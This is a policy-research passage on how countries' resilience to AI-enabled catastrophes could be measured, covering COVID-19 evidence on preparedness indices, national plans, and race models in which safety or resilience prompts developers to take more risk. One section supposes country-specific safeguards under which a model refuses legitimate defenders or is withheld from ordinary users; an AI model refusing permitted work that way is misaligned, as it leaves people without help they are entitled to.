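Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only 59 countries with complete monthly records so that they would not have to rely on modelled deaths. Across the whole sample, countries with higher GHS scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's overall development. That seems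 the best reading so far, but the sample leans towards richer countries, and splitting it leaves two small groups in which a real effect is easy to miss.

The link with lower mortality is better supported for the index's "risk environment" category than for the rest. This category covers conditions such as government effectiveness, political stability, inequality and infrastructure. It was the only category still linked with lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues used the other death estimates, and Jang and colleagues found that only it and early detection mattered in 2021. But Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link for it or for a separate measure of government effectiveness.

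The United States shows why such conditions might matter. It had the highest overall GHS score but ranked only 30th of 57 high-income countries on risk environment, and 40 of those countries had a lower mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues blame differences in strategy between states, early rules that slowed the rollout of tests, and mixed messages to the public. A country with plenty of experts could have the same trouble with AI if it had not agreed on who may order a company to shut a system down.

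Some of what looked like good government was also the benefit of geography. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions and found that age-standardised excess mortality on islands averaged about a third of the level elsewhere. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre found that the GHS Index predicted outcomes for non-island jurisdictions. An island could use the same advantage against an engineered pathogen by closing its border early, but being an island would not help against malware.

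### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues found that interpersonal trust, measured by the share of survey respondents who said most people can be trusted, accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates between countries. Trust in government accounted for 7.4%. Their model implies that if every country had reached at least Denmark's level, about the 75th percentile, there would have been 40.3% fewer infections worldwide for interpersonal trust (uncertainty interval 24.3% to 51.4%) and 12.9% fewer for trust in government (5.7% to 17.8%).

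Those figures hold only if trust causes the difference, and some of the evidence is consistent with that. Trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died, which makes sense if it works by persuading people to keep their distance rather than by improving their treatment. Trust was also associated with higher vaccine coverage in middle-income and high-income countries.

But the team tested each trait separately, and low interpersonal trust is closely correlated with inequality and corruption, so the 40% figure may include the effects of both. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their neighbours and government behaved in the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues found only a small link between public confidence in government and lower mortality once they allowed for income, and none for trust in medical advice. The evidence that trust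 helps is worth taking seriously, but it isn't strong enough to estimate the size of the effect.

Trust would matter most in AI catastrophes that require millions of people to change their behaviour, such as a pandemic. After a cyberattack, technicians do much of the work, but the public can still make things worse, for example by rushing to withdraw savings that are safe. AI also creates a new difficulty, because a population that recovers faster by acting promptly on official messages will also do itself more damage if an attacker forges them.

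### Social ties

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, since every town has the same national government and much the same laws. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has made several such comparisons in Japan. In *The Power of People* (2011), he studied how quickly Kobe's nine wards regained their populations after the 1995 earthquake. After allowing for damage, population density, economic conditions and inequality, he found that social capital (the networks and trust that let people act together) was the strongest predictor of population recovery. In the Mano district, neighbours who had campaigned together for years organised themselves to put out fires, while people in nearby Mikura stood and watched their homes burn.

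Aldrich reached a similar conclusion about Tokyo after the 1923 earthquake. Aldrich and Sawada (2015) then examined deaths in 133 municipalities struck by the 2011 tsunami, where between none and about a tenth of residents died. The height of the wave mattered a great deal, but places with stronger social ties also lost fewer people. Residents had roughly forty minutes between the earthquake and the wave, and some used that time to carry elderly neighbours to higher ground.

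Nine wards are very few for a statistical comparison, and Aldrich had to measure social ties through stand-ins such as voter turnout and the number of non-profit groups, which may partly reflect income or age. A ward can also regain its population without the original residents coming back. Still, the finding recurs across disasters decades apart, and the way neighbours help is easy to observe. But close ties can also do harm. In Indian villages after the 2004 tsunami, Aldrich found that tight-knit groups could shut outsiders, including Dalits, out of aid.

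Neighbours can reduce the harm while essential services are down, even though they can't restore a payment network or clean malware from a hospital's servers. During the Spanish blackout, someone who knew that a neighbour used a home ventilator could have checked on her when the phones failed. This kind of help would probably work much the same way in an AI-enabled disaster, because it depends on which service people have lost and hardly at all on what caused the outage.

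### Openness of information

Openness is the hardest of these causes to test because secrecy distorts the data. A government that hides deaths looks resilient in the raw figures, and so does one that can't count them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully. It cites a post-mortem study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID deaths as the official count. Raw comparisons therefore make countries that keep honest and competent records look less resilient than they are relative to others.

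The direct evidence is weak. In the 2023 study, countries that published more of their disease data had lower mortality, with a correlation of about −0.31, but the link was too small to distinguish from zero after controlling for income. Kahn's finding about democracies offers indirect support, as does Amartya Sen's argument that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because officials there can't ignore hunger for long. But democracies differ from dictatorships in many other ways.

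Comparisons of countries' AI incidents suffer from the same distortion, because a country that makes companies report every breach will seem to have more breaches than one that doesn't require reports. This makes it hard to test Drexel and Withers's claim that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to begin in China. If China censors news of accidents, as they say, a low count of published Chinese accidents can't refute the claim, but the censorship doesn't show that there were many accidents either.

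### Experience of earlier shocks

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Philip Riris and colleagues, 2024) compared sixteen regions over as much as 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population size. It measured how far the population fell in each downturn and how well it recovered. Populations that had gone through frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. Farming and herding societies suffered more downturns but were more resilient overall.

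The result is similar to Holling's example of a forest where repeated budworm outbreaks helped keep all the species alive. People may have learned from bad times to store food or spread out their fields. But some of the pattern could appear without any learning, because only populations that survive their early downturns can go on to have many. Radiocarbon dates are also too imprecise to show a bad year or even a bad decade clearly. A recovery in this record may have taken generations, far longer than a hospital can go without power.

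Recent experience might work faster, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. People often credit Taiwan's early success against COVID-19 to its 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Taiwan did well at preventing infections but had a high fatality ratio, so whatever it had learned helped more with preventing infections than with keeping infected people alive.

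A country could learn from small AI incidents to keep offline backups and practise manual work. It would learn much less about an attacker that adapts to its defences if none of those incidents involved one. Learning from frequent incidents also means suffering a lot of harm, and the prehistoric data can't show whether countries could learn the same things from exercises.

### Help from other countries

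The pandemic is better evidence than earthquakes of what happens when a shock reaches almost everyone. Some outside help continued. Ledesma and colleagues found slightly lower mortality in countries with cross-border agreements on health emergencies, even with income held constant. They point to the European Union, where some countries took in hospital patients from overwhelmed neighbours. Those countries had room because waves of infection did not fill every country's hospitals at the same time.

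Every country wanted vaccines at once, and the rich ones could pay more. A fault in an AI model used around the world would probably set off a similar competition for the few engineers able to fix it, and a poor country might wait longest even if its institutions were excellent. Noy's finding that trade reduces the economic damage may also not hold when many countries are hit at once, because it comes from natural disasters, which usually leave most of a country's trading partners able to trade.

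## How countries' readiness for AI shocks is scored

A composite index can help a government, or a company deciding where to release a new AI model, estimate how well a country would cope with an AI catastrophe before one happens. Researchers create the index by combining facts about the country, such as how many doctors it has and whether it has a plan for epidemics, into a single number. Most existing indices measure readiness for natural disasters, epidemics or ordinary cyberattacks, so anyone who uses them for AI has to work out which parts still apply.

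### From indicators to one number

The INFORM Risk Index is a convenient example because its formula is short and public. The European Commission develops it with United Nations and humanitarian agencies to show where a crisis could overwhelm a country's ability to respond. The 2024 edition combined 74 indicators for 191 countries.

Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, describe how the developers put the indicators on one scale. They take the lowest and highest values from ten years of data, ignoring extreme ones, and calculate

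score = 10 × (country's value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

Suppose the share of people without electricity ranges from 0 to 80%. A country where 20% have none scores 2.5. For doctors per person, where more is better, the developers turn the scale round so that a higher score always means more risk. They then average the scores in stages until three remain: *H* for hazard and exposure, *V* for vulnerability and *C* for lack of coping capacity. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* combines these as

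risk = ∛(*H* × *V* × *C*).

The cube root returns the result to a scale from 0 to 10. A rich country might rely much more heavily on digital services than a poorer one.

| | *H* | *V* | *C* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Poorer country | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Rich country, exposure at the maximum | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |

The rich country is far more exposed to hazards but has the lower risk score, because it is less vulnerable and better able to cope. Increasing its exposure by a quarter, to the maximum of 10, raises its risk score by only about 8%. Its exposure would have to reach 31.5 for its risk to match the poorer country's. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) gives the Philippines a real score of 5.3, which puts it in the "medium" risk class.

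This suits natural disasters. Applying the formula to AI-enabled attacks means assuming that coping capacity mostly makes up for digital dependence, and whether it does is still an open question.

Most single hazards hardly affect the overall score. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that it had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of people exposed to earthquakes, and 0.02 for tsunamis. Hazard and exposure as a whole has a correlation of 0.86 with the overall score, but it mainly reflects armed conflict. Japan's natural hazard score is the highest of any country but is only 8.3, even though four of its seven component hazards score above 9. If the developers added AI-assisted attacks as one more hazard, the new indicator would probably have little effect on the overall score too.

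The auditors also recalculated the index 5,000 times with varied weights and methods, and the risk classes changed little. This suggests that the calculations are robust, but it can't show whether the indicators suit a different kind of shock. INFORM's developers count a high number of internet users as a sign of coping capacity, presumably because people online can receive warnings and find help. In a cyberattack, having more internet users also means that more people could lose a service they rely on.

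The Joint Research Centre's *Results and data* reports that coping capacity improved worldwide between the 2016 and 2025 editions, but exposure and vulnerability rose by more. The same could easily happen with AI if a country hires more responders each year but moves its hospitals and payments onto AI systems even faster.

### A framework designed for AI

Gandhi and colleagues designed their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework specifically for AI. They sort its indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and give worked examples for two kinds of attack.

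| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds; population health; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install security fixes | Emergency plans and services; disease surveillance; medical stockpiles; trained responders and specialists |
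| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; secure software design; protection of critical infrastructure; public understanding of AI | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning; protection of the health system; citizens' own preparations |

Income, poverty, state capacity, democracy and peace count towards vulnerability in both columns. Adaptive capacity also includes newer tools, such as AI systems that watch for outbreaks or find flaws in software. Assessors could fill in the table from statistics, expert opinion or questionnaires for officials. The team considered including loss of control over AI systems but decided that the definitions were not yet good enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it.

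Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of the results were easy to interpret. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only 15% of its government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. In a small survey in Queensland, two of six hospitals had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the past year. Companies selling synthetic DNA had no legal duty to check whether an order matched a dangerous pathogen.

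Other results could mean opposite things. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with about 20% across the OECD. Attackers may target Australia more often, or its businesses may be better at noticing attacks and more willing to report them. The team estimated the supply of security professionals from the number of Australian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, 1.8 million, although most developers don't work in security. Peter Cihon, a member of the team, was at GitHub when he contributed. The team also used a B− that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies after comparing it with a NATO standard.

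The team identified gaps in four areas: medical stockpiles and supply chains, DNA screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, government cybersecurity, and the cyber workforce. It did not attempt an overall score, and it had no baseline because it had not defined adequate resilience or collected matching data for other countries. Without a baseline, readers cannot judge whether 1.8 million developers are enough, though they can see that 15% compliance is poor.

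Rankings from other indices only partly fill this gap, because a high rank can mostly reflect how little other countries have done. Australia, for example, came second in the world for oversight of risky biological research with a score of 50 out of 100 and no rule on DNA screening.

### Setting safeguards by country

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use these assessments to adjust their safeguards for each jurisdiction. A model with some ability to assist cyberattacks might be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to them. In a country that isn't, the developer might run different tests before release or have the model refuse more requests.

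This makes some sense, because the hypothetical attack on hospitals and banks cost country B four and a half times as much as country A. But the person who asks a model for help and the hospital under attack are often in different countries. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to use a model against B, 20 from B and 80 from A. If the developer's safeguards stop 90% of the attempts made in B but only 50% of those made in the better-prepared A, 42 attempts get through. With the stricter safeguards in both countries, only 10 would. An attacker in B could also disguise their location. For attacks that cross borders, developers would do better to set safeguards according to the least prepared country an attacker can reach.

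Strict safeguards would also have drawbacks for B. A request to find a flaw in hospital software could come from a criminal, or from one of the dozen people at B's response centre who need to find the flaw first. If the model refuses both, the country with the weakest defences also gets the least help improving them. Developers could give verified defenders fuller access, but a small clinic in a poor country may struggle to prove its identity. A developer might also decide that a country with a low score is not worth the trouble and withhold the model from everyone there, including teachers and doctors who want it for ordinary work.

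If scores were used this way, a government that expected a better score to bring better access would have a reason to give overly favorable answers. Developers would have a reason to believe those answers, because customers like models that refuse less. Gandhi and colleagues are wary of letting developers alone decide which harms matter and want affected communities to take part. They also describe the framework as a preliminary input to risk assessment. This caution seems right, since nobody has yet checked the framework's indicators against actual harm from AI.

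### What the established indices measure

Three established indices cover parts of the problem. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which was tested by COVID-19, covers epidemics. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. Only the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index is about AI.

| | GHS Index, 2021 (0–100) | ITU tier, 2024 (1 is best) | IMF AI Preparedness Index, 2023 (0–1) |
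|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.9 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Australia | 71.1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Finland | 70.9 | 1 | 0.76 |
| China | 47.5 | 2 | 0.64 |
| India | 42.8 | 1 | 0.49 |

The 2021 edition of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index is still the latest to cover the whole world. Its researchers used public information to answer 171 questions about each country. *Global Health Security Index*, from the People's Archive of Rural India, gives the average score as 38.9 and the lowest as 16, for Somalia. China ranked 52nd of 195 countries, according to the GHS Index's *China* (2021).

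A plain average can hide a serious weakness because high scores fully make up for low ones. The GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) profile gives a health system score of 75.2, the plain average of seven parts. Three parts, including infection control, score 100, but access to healthcare scores only 33.5, against a world average of 55.2. The geometric mean (the seventh root of the seven scores' product), which is how INFORM combines its three dimensions, is about 70. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), which helped build the index, lets users change the weights, but users then need a reason for the weights they choose. For an engineered pathogen, access to healthcare might deserve more weight, because the first cases may go undetected if patients can't see a doctor.

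China's health system score of 51.8 includes two zeros, one of them for communicating with health workers in an emergency. The index uses only published information, so a zero can mean that a country has no plan or that it has not published one.

The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) updates the scores for 54 African countries, whose average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. Brown University's *New Africa Health Security Index reveals how rising threats and health emergencies* (2026) describes the continent as nearly 30% more prepared, but this takes a score based on a list of questions too literally. The biggest gain, 20 points, was in detecting and reporting outbreaks. The score for "risk environment", the category with the best-supported link to lower mortality during COVID-19, fell by 1.7 points. Researchers finished collecting data in January 2026, so the scores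 may not show the full effect of recent cuts in American and European aid.

African countries scored lowest on some of the measures that matter most for AI-enabled biology. Their average score for overseeing dual-use research, which could help people cause an outbreak as well as prevent one, was 1.85 out of 100. At least seven of the countries have an active market in synthetic DNA, but none of the 54 legally requires sellers to screen orders. Rich countries can lack this requirement too, as Australia did.

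The ITU's index measures countries' commitment to cybersecurity through their laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation (ITU, 2024). It put 46 countries in its top tier, including Rwanda, Pakistan and Australia but not Canada. That same year, only 15% of Australia's government bodies met the required practices. A country can score well for having good laws and a national response centre even if most of its departments don't follow the rules.

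ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) explains that each government chooses a contact, who fills in a questionnaire and supplies evidence for ITU staff to check. This should catch false claims about whether a law exists, but checking how quickly a hospital could switch to working without its network would be much harder. Until the next edition, due in late 2027, the index's tiers describe countries as they were before the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model.

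The IMF's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready a country is to benefit from AI, not how well it would withstand a shock. Its name makes it easy to misuse as a measure of resilience. The index combines digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore had the highest score, 0.80. Skilled workers and effective regulators would help in a crisis, but a government that moved all its services online and closed the offices that handled them on paper could raise its score while becoming less resilient.

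### What governments have planned

National plans set out who is supposed to do what, which scores mostly leave out. Finland's approach, called comprehensive security, grew out of the Cold War, when the country prepared its army, industry and citizens to act together if war came. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* notes that Finland kept this system after 1991, while many of its neighbours dismantled theirs. Finland also runs annual courses in which politicians, business leaders and journalists train together for crises.

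The Finnish government renewed its Security Strategy for Society in January 2025. The strategy lists seven functions that society must keep going, including leadership, internal security and the supply of essential goods, and makes ministries responsible for them. A separate agency keeps emergency stocks. Planning around functions suits AI risk because a pharmacy that has lost its payment system needs much the same backup whatever caused the failure. Brookings credits the approach with "extraordinary national cohesion", but it offers no measurements and is trying to persuade Americans to copy Finland.

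The European Commission published its Preparedness Union Strategy, which has thirty main actions, in March 2025. The Commission wants households to be able to manage without help for at least 72 hours, and it plans larger shared stockpiles, regular EU-wide exercises and a crisis hub to coordinate across borders. The strategy covers all hazards, as Finland's does. Civil protection remains a national responsibility, so the Commission can fund and coordinate but cannot order a member state to act, for example by training its nurses to use paper records.

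Britain's Resilience Action Plan followed in July 2025. It committed the government to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the public and businesses prepare, and strengthen the public sector's emergency system. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that makes other emergencies more likely or more severe. That description fits gradual harms such as the spread of AI-assisted fraud better than it fits an attack that spreads over one weekend, when the immediate need is for a department that knows it is in charge.

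China's top-level emergency plan lists AI among the risks that officials should guard against, but only briefly and without a response procedure specific to AI. The Communist Party and the State Council issued the plan in February 2025, replacing one that was nearly twenty years old. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security, grades them by severity, and assigns responsibility to different levels of government. The brief mention of AI could still matter if it leads ministries and provinces to write more detailed plans. A plan also depends on local officials reporting bad news, which Drexel and Withers doubt they would do.

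Brookings describes US preparedness as split among dozens of federal and state agencies with inconsistent mandates. It proposes a national resilience directorate in the White House to set common budgets and standards. Its main evidence of danger is that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had entered the networks of American energy, water and telecommunications companies. Private firms own most of this infrastructure, so the government must rely largely on contracts, grants and rules.

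In March 2025 President Trump signed an order giving states and local governments a larger role in preparedness, which makes protection depend more on each state's own plans and leaves poor states more exposed. But in July his administration's AI Action Plan asked the federal cybersecurity agency to add AI systems to its incident response guides. It also called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Gandhi and colleagues count measures of this kind as adaptive capacity, and such specific measures are easier to check than a general promise of resilience.

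Planning around essential functions can prepare a country for the effects of an AI shock without covering how to stop its source. If the attack in country B used a model running on a foreign company's servers, B's officials would need to reach someone at that company on a Saturday and get them to agree to cut off the attackers. Officials in Washington or Beijing could put direct pressure on a developer at home. Australia depends heavily on foreign technology companies and doesn't develop frontier models, so its officials would have to ask a foreign developer for help.

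## Models of how resilience changes a race to build AI

How well a country could cope with an accident may affect how hard AI developers try to avoid one. Economists and political scientists study such choices with mathematical models of races. These models can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and a modest change in assumptions is enough to reverse the conclusion about resilience. The models can't be used to predict the chance of a catastrophe, because researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

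### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Lowering *s* always raises a team's score, but this helps less when *μ* is large, because differences in capability then decide most races.

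Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, since enmity matters only if the AI works. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

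*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as rivals and enmity increase, and rises as skill matters more.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is the probability that its AI would work, and so its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

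Setting *μ* to 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The chance of disaster is lowest in every column when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (*μ* = 4, with enmity 0.5), the chance falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five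 teams is seldom weak.

Later models partly agree. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms moves a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed, which fits the older result about rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on a cutoff.

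The effect of secrecy is harder to determine. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. This result may differ from that of the 2013 model because the teams in that model choose only once. Firms that interact repeatedly can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it.

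### Why a safer technology can make the race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds the option of waiting to deploy a dangerous technology after learning to build it. Two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe and effective. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, and a state loses *e*, which is always less than 1, if its rival wins the race.

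In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and each state has a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level. A state that uses a version one level below the most powerful it could build runs a 5% risk of disaster. They then vary the risk from using the most powerful version, and the states' behaviour changes when that risk reaches about 17% and again at about 20%. The last column shows the totals from solving their equations for one value in each of the three resulting ranges, assuming the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

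| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the most powerful | About 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful version throughout | About 16% |

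Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 15% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states stop holding back. Each state's decision also puts pressure on the other. Once neither state is holding back, further safety improvements reduce the total risk, but in this example it never gets back to 4%. Even if the most powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, at 5%, the total would still be slightly above 5%.

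This result occurs only if the states were already showing some restraint. At an enmity of 0.6, they keep using their most powerful versions even when the risk is higher, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. Reducing enmity never raises total risk in this model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the general effect as safety measures being "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". If the benefit is only attenuated, the world is still safer than before.

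Falling behind can also make a state reckless. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard gambles on it, and total risk falls if it catches up. If the technology has almost no chance, the laggard gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to recklessness, this time in human players. The experiment kept the rules of a two-person race fixed and varied how much private risk an unsafe choice carried. If people care more about their position in the race than about the size of the risk, as the title suggests, protecting them from the consequences may change their behaviour less than these models predict.

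Stafford and colleagues found much the same pattern with more than two states, and with disasters that harm only the state responsible. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety research until it makes a powerful weapon much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead, but they don't conclude that safety research is bad. Nobody has measured the thresholds for a real technology, so a researcher who followed this advice would have to guess whether the world was above or below them.

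### Adding resilience to the choice

Safety research makes an accident less likely, while resilience makes it less damaging. Halving either the likelihood or the damage halves the expected loss, so the two look similar to someone who decides by expected loss. Resilience could therefore weaken restraint in the same way as safety research.

A simple model shows how. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. One actor, which could be a country with its own AI industry, chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, at a cost of 50*s*² in gains from the race. It has an accident with probability 1 − *s*, and the accident costs it 80 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is its resilience. At *r* = 0.5, for example, it avoids half of the damage. The actor wants to minimise

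50*s*² + 80 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*).

As safety increases, the actor's gains fall at a rate of 100*s* and its expected damage falls at a rate of 80 × (1 − *r*). The actor's best choice is *s* = 0.8 × (1 − *r*), where the two rates are equal. A bystander, such as a neighbouring country, has no resilience and loses the full 80 in every accident.

| Resilience | Safety | Chance of accident | Race gains given up | Actor's expected accident loss | Bystander's expected loss |
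|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.3 | About 7 | About 74 |
| 0.5, with a rule fixing safety at 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 32 | 8 | 16 |

At a resilience of 0.5, the actor uses its protection to go faster, so it expects to lose more to accidents than it did with no resilience. Going faster is still rational for the actor, because its total cost, including the gains it gives up, falls from 48 to 32. The bystander loses 32 more, which raises their combined cost from 64 to 80. Adding the safety rule would lower the combined cost to 56, the lowest of the three cases, but the actor would still prefer no rule because following it would raise its own total cost from 32 to 40.

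The actor's accident loss peaks at a resilience of about 0.38 and returns to its original level at 0.75. It falls after the peak because the chance of an accident can rise only so far. Resilience that halves the damage from each accident reduces the expected loss unless accidents become more than twice as likely. In the table they became three times as likely, which was possible only because they started at 20%. Accidents that already have a 60% chance can't become twice as likely, so a reckless actor has less scope to cancel out its own protection, though none of this helps the bystander.

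The result also depends on who bears the damage. The actor in the table bears all of its own losses, but an AI company might bear only a fraction of the losses when hospitals fail. Suppose a company makes the same choice but bears a quarter of the 80 that society loses. It chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and society's expected loss is 64. If society becomes resilient enough to halve the damage, the company lowers its safety level to 0.1, and society's expected loss falls to 36. Resilience backfires most when the developer was careful because it feared the damage, since a developer with little to fear has little caution to lose.

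The actor must also know about its resilience and trust it before it changes its behaviour. If a developer never hears that hospitals have improved their backups, it has no reason to act differently, and the hospitals get the full benefit. An actor that overestimates its resilience would do worse than the table shows. The shape of the safety cost matters too. At 50*s*², each further bit of caution is more expensive than the last, so a developer that feels safer saves a lot by relaxing. If the safety work consisted mostly of cheap tests, dropping them would save little.

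In the model, resilience can also reduce the harm from every accident. If one accident in a hundred were irreversible and the actor ignored this, a resilience of 0.5 would raise the chance of an irreversible accident from 0.2% to 0.6%. That increase could cancel out the reduction in harm from ordinary accidents, as the rarest shock in a country's risk profile can.

Rivals are missing from the illustration, but the 2013 race can include resilience with one change. Let a disaster be worth *d* to every team instead of 0, because society survives it in better shape. When nobody knows any team's capability, the same calculation as before gives

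*s* = *μ* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (*e* × *n*).

With five teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, raising *d* from 0 to 0.4 lowers safety from 0.4 to 0.24, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 76%. But each disaster does 40% less harm, so the expected loss falls by about a quarter. Teams racing against rivals still have an incentive to relax safety, but whether this leaves people worse off still depends on how risky the race was to begin with.

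### Resilience as a way to win

Jackson starts from the losses that AI incidents cause for whoever uses the technology. He borrows a distinction between two races from Ding, another scholar of AI competition. The sprint is the race to develop a sufficiently advanced AI. The marathon follows, as countries and companies use the technology and its benefits build up over the years. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce those benefits, so the winner of the marathon is whoever accumulates the most net benefit. Resilience reduces each competitor's losses.

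He thinks governments have largely missed this. The American, Chinese and European strategies he reviews all include measures to manage AI risk, but none treats resilience as a source of national advantage in the way he proposes. A government that sees the competition only as a sprint will tend to see time spent managing risk as time lost.

Jackson describes four futures between a world of abundance and a cataclysm, and compares AI incidents to fires. In the first, the fires are small and mostly local, and they cost far less than AI brings in. In the second, they are larger or more frequent, and AI's benefits only modestly exceed the costs. The third is a wildfire, in which costs slightly exceed benefits, and firms and countries often suffer from incidents that others caused. The fourth is a firestorm, in which the damage is nearly catastrophic.

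For the two middle futures, he considers a runner-up in the sprint whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. In the second future, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the third, the winner's losses grow while the runner-up makes a small gain. He gives no data for this illustration, but invented numbers can show how much the outcome depends on which future occurs. Suppose AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year and the winner has a five-year head start.

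| Future | Winner's yearly cost | Runner-up's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | When the runner-up is ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | 20 | 19 | 80 | 81 | 400 years after it starts |
| 2. Small net benefit | 95 | 90.25 | 5 | 9.75 | About 5.3 years after it starts |
| 3. Small net cost | 105 | 99.75 | −5 | 0.25 | From the start |
| 4. Large net cost | 200 | 190 | −100 | −90 | From the start, though both lose heavily |

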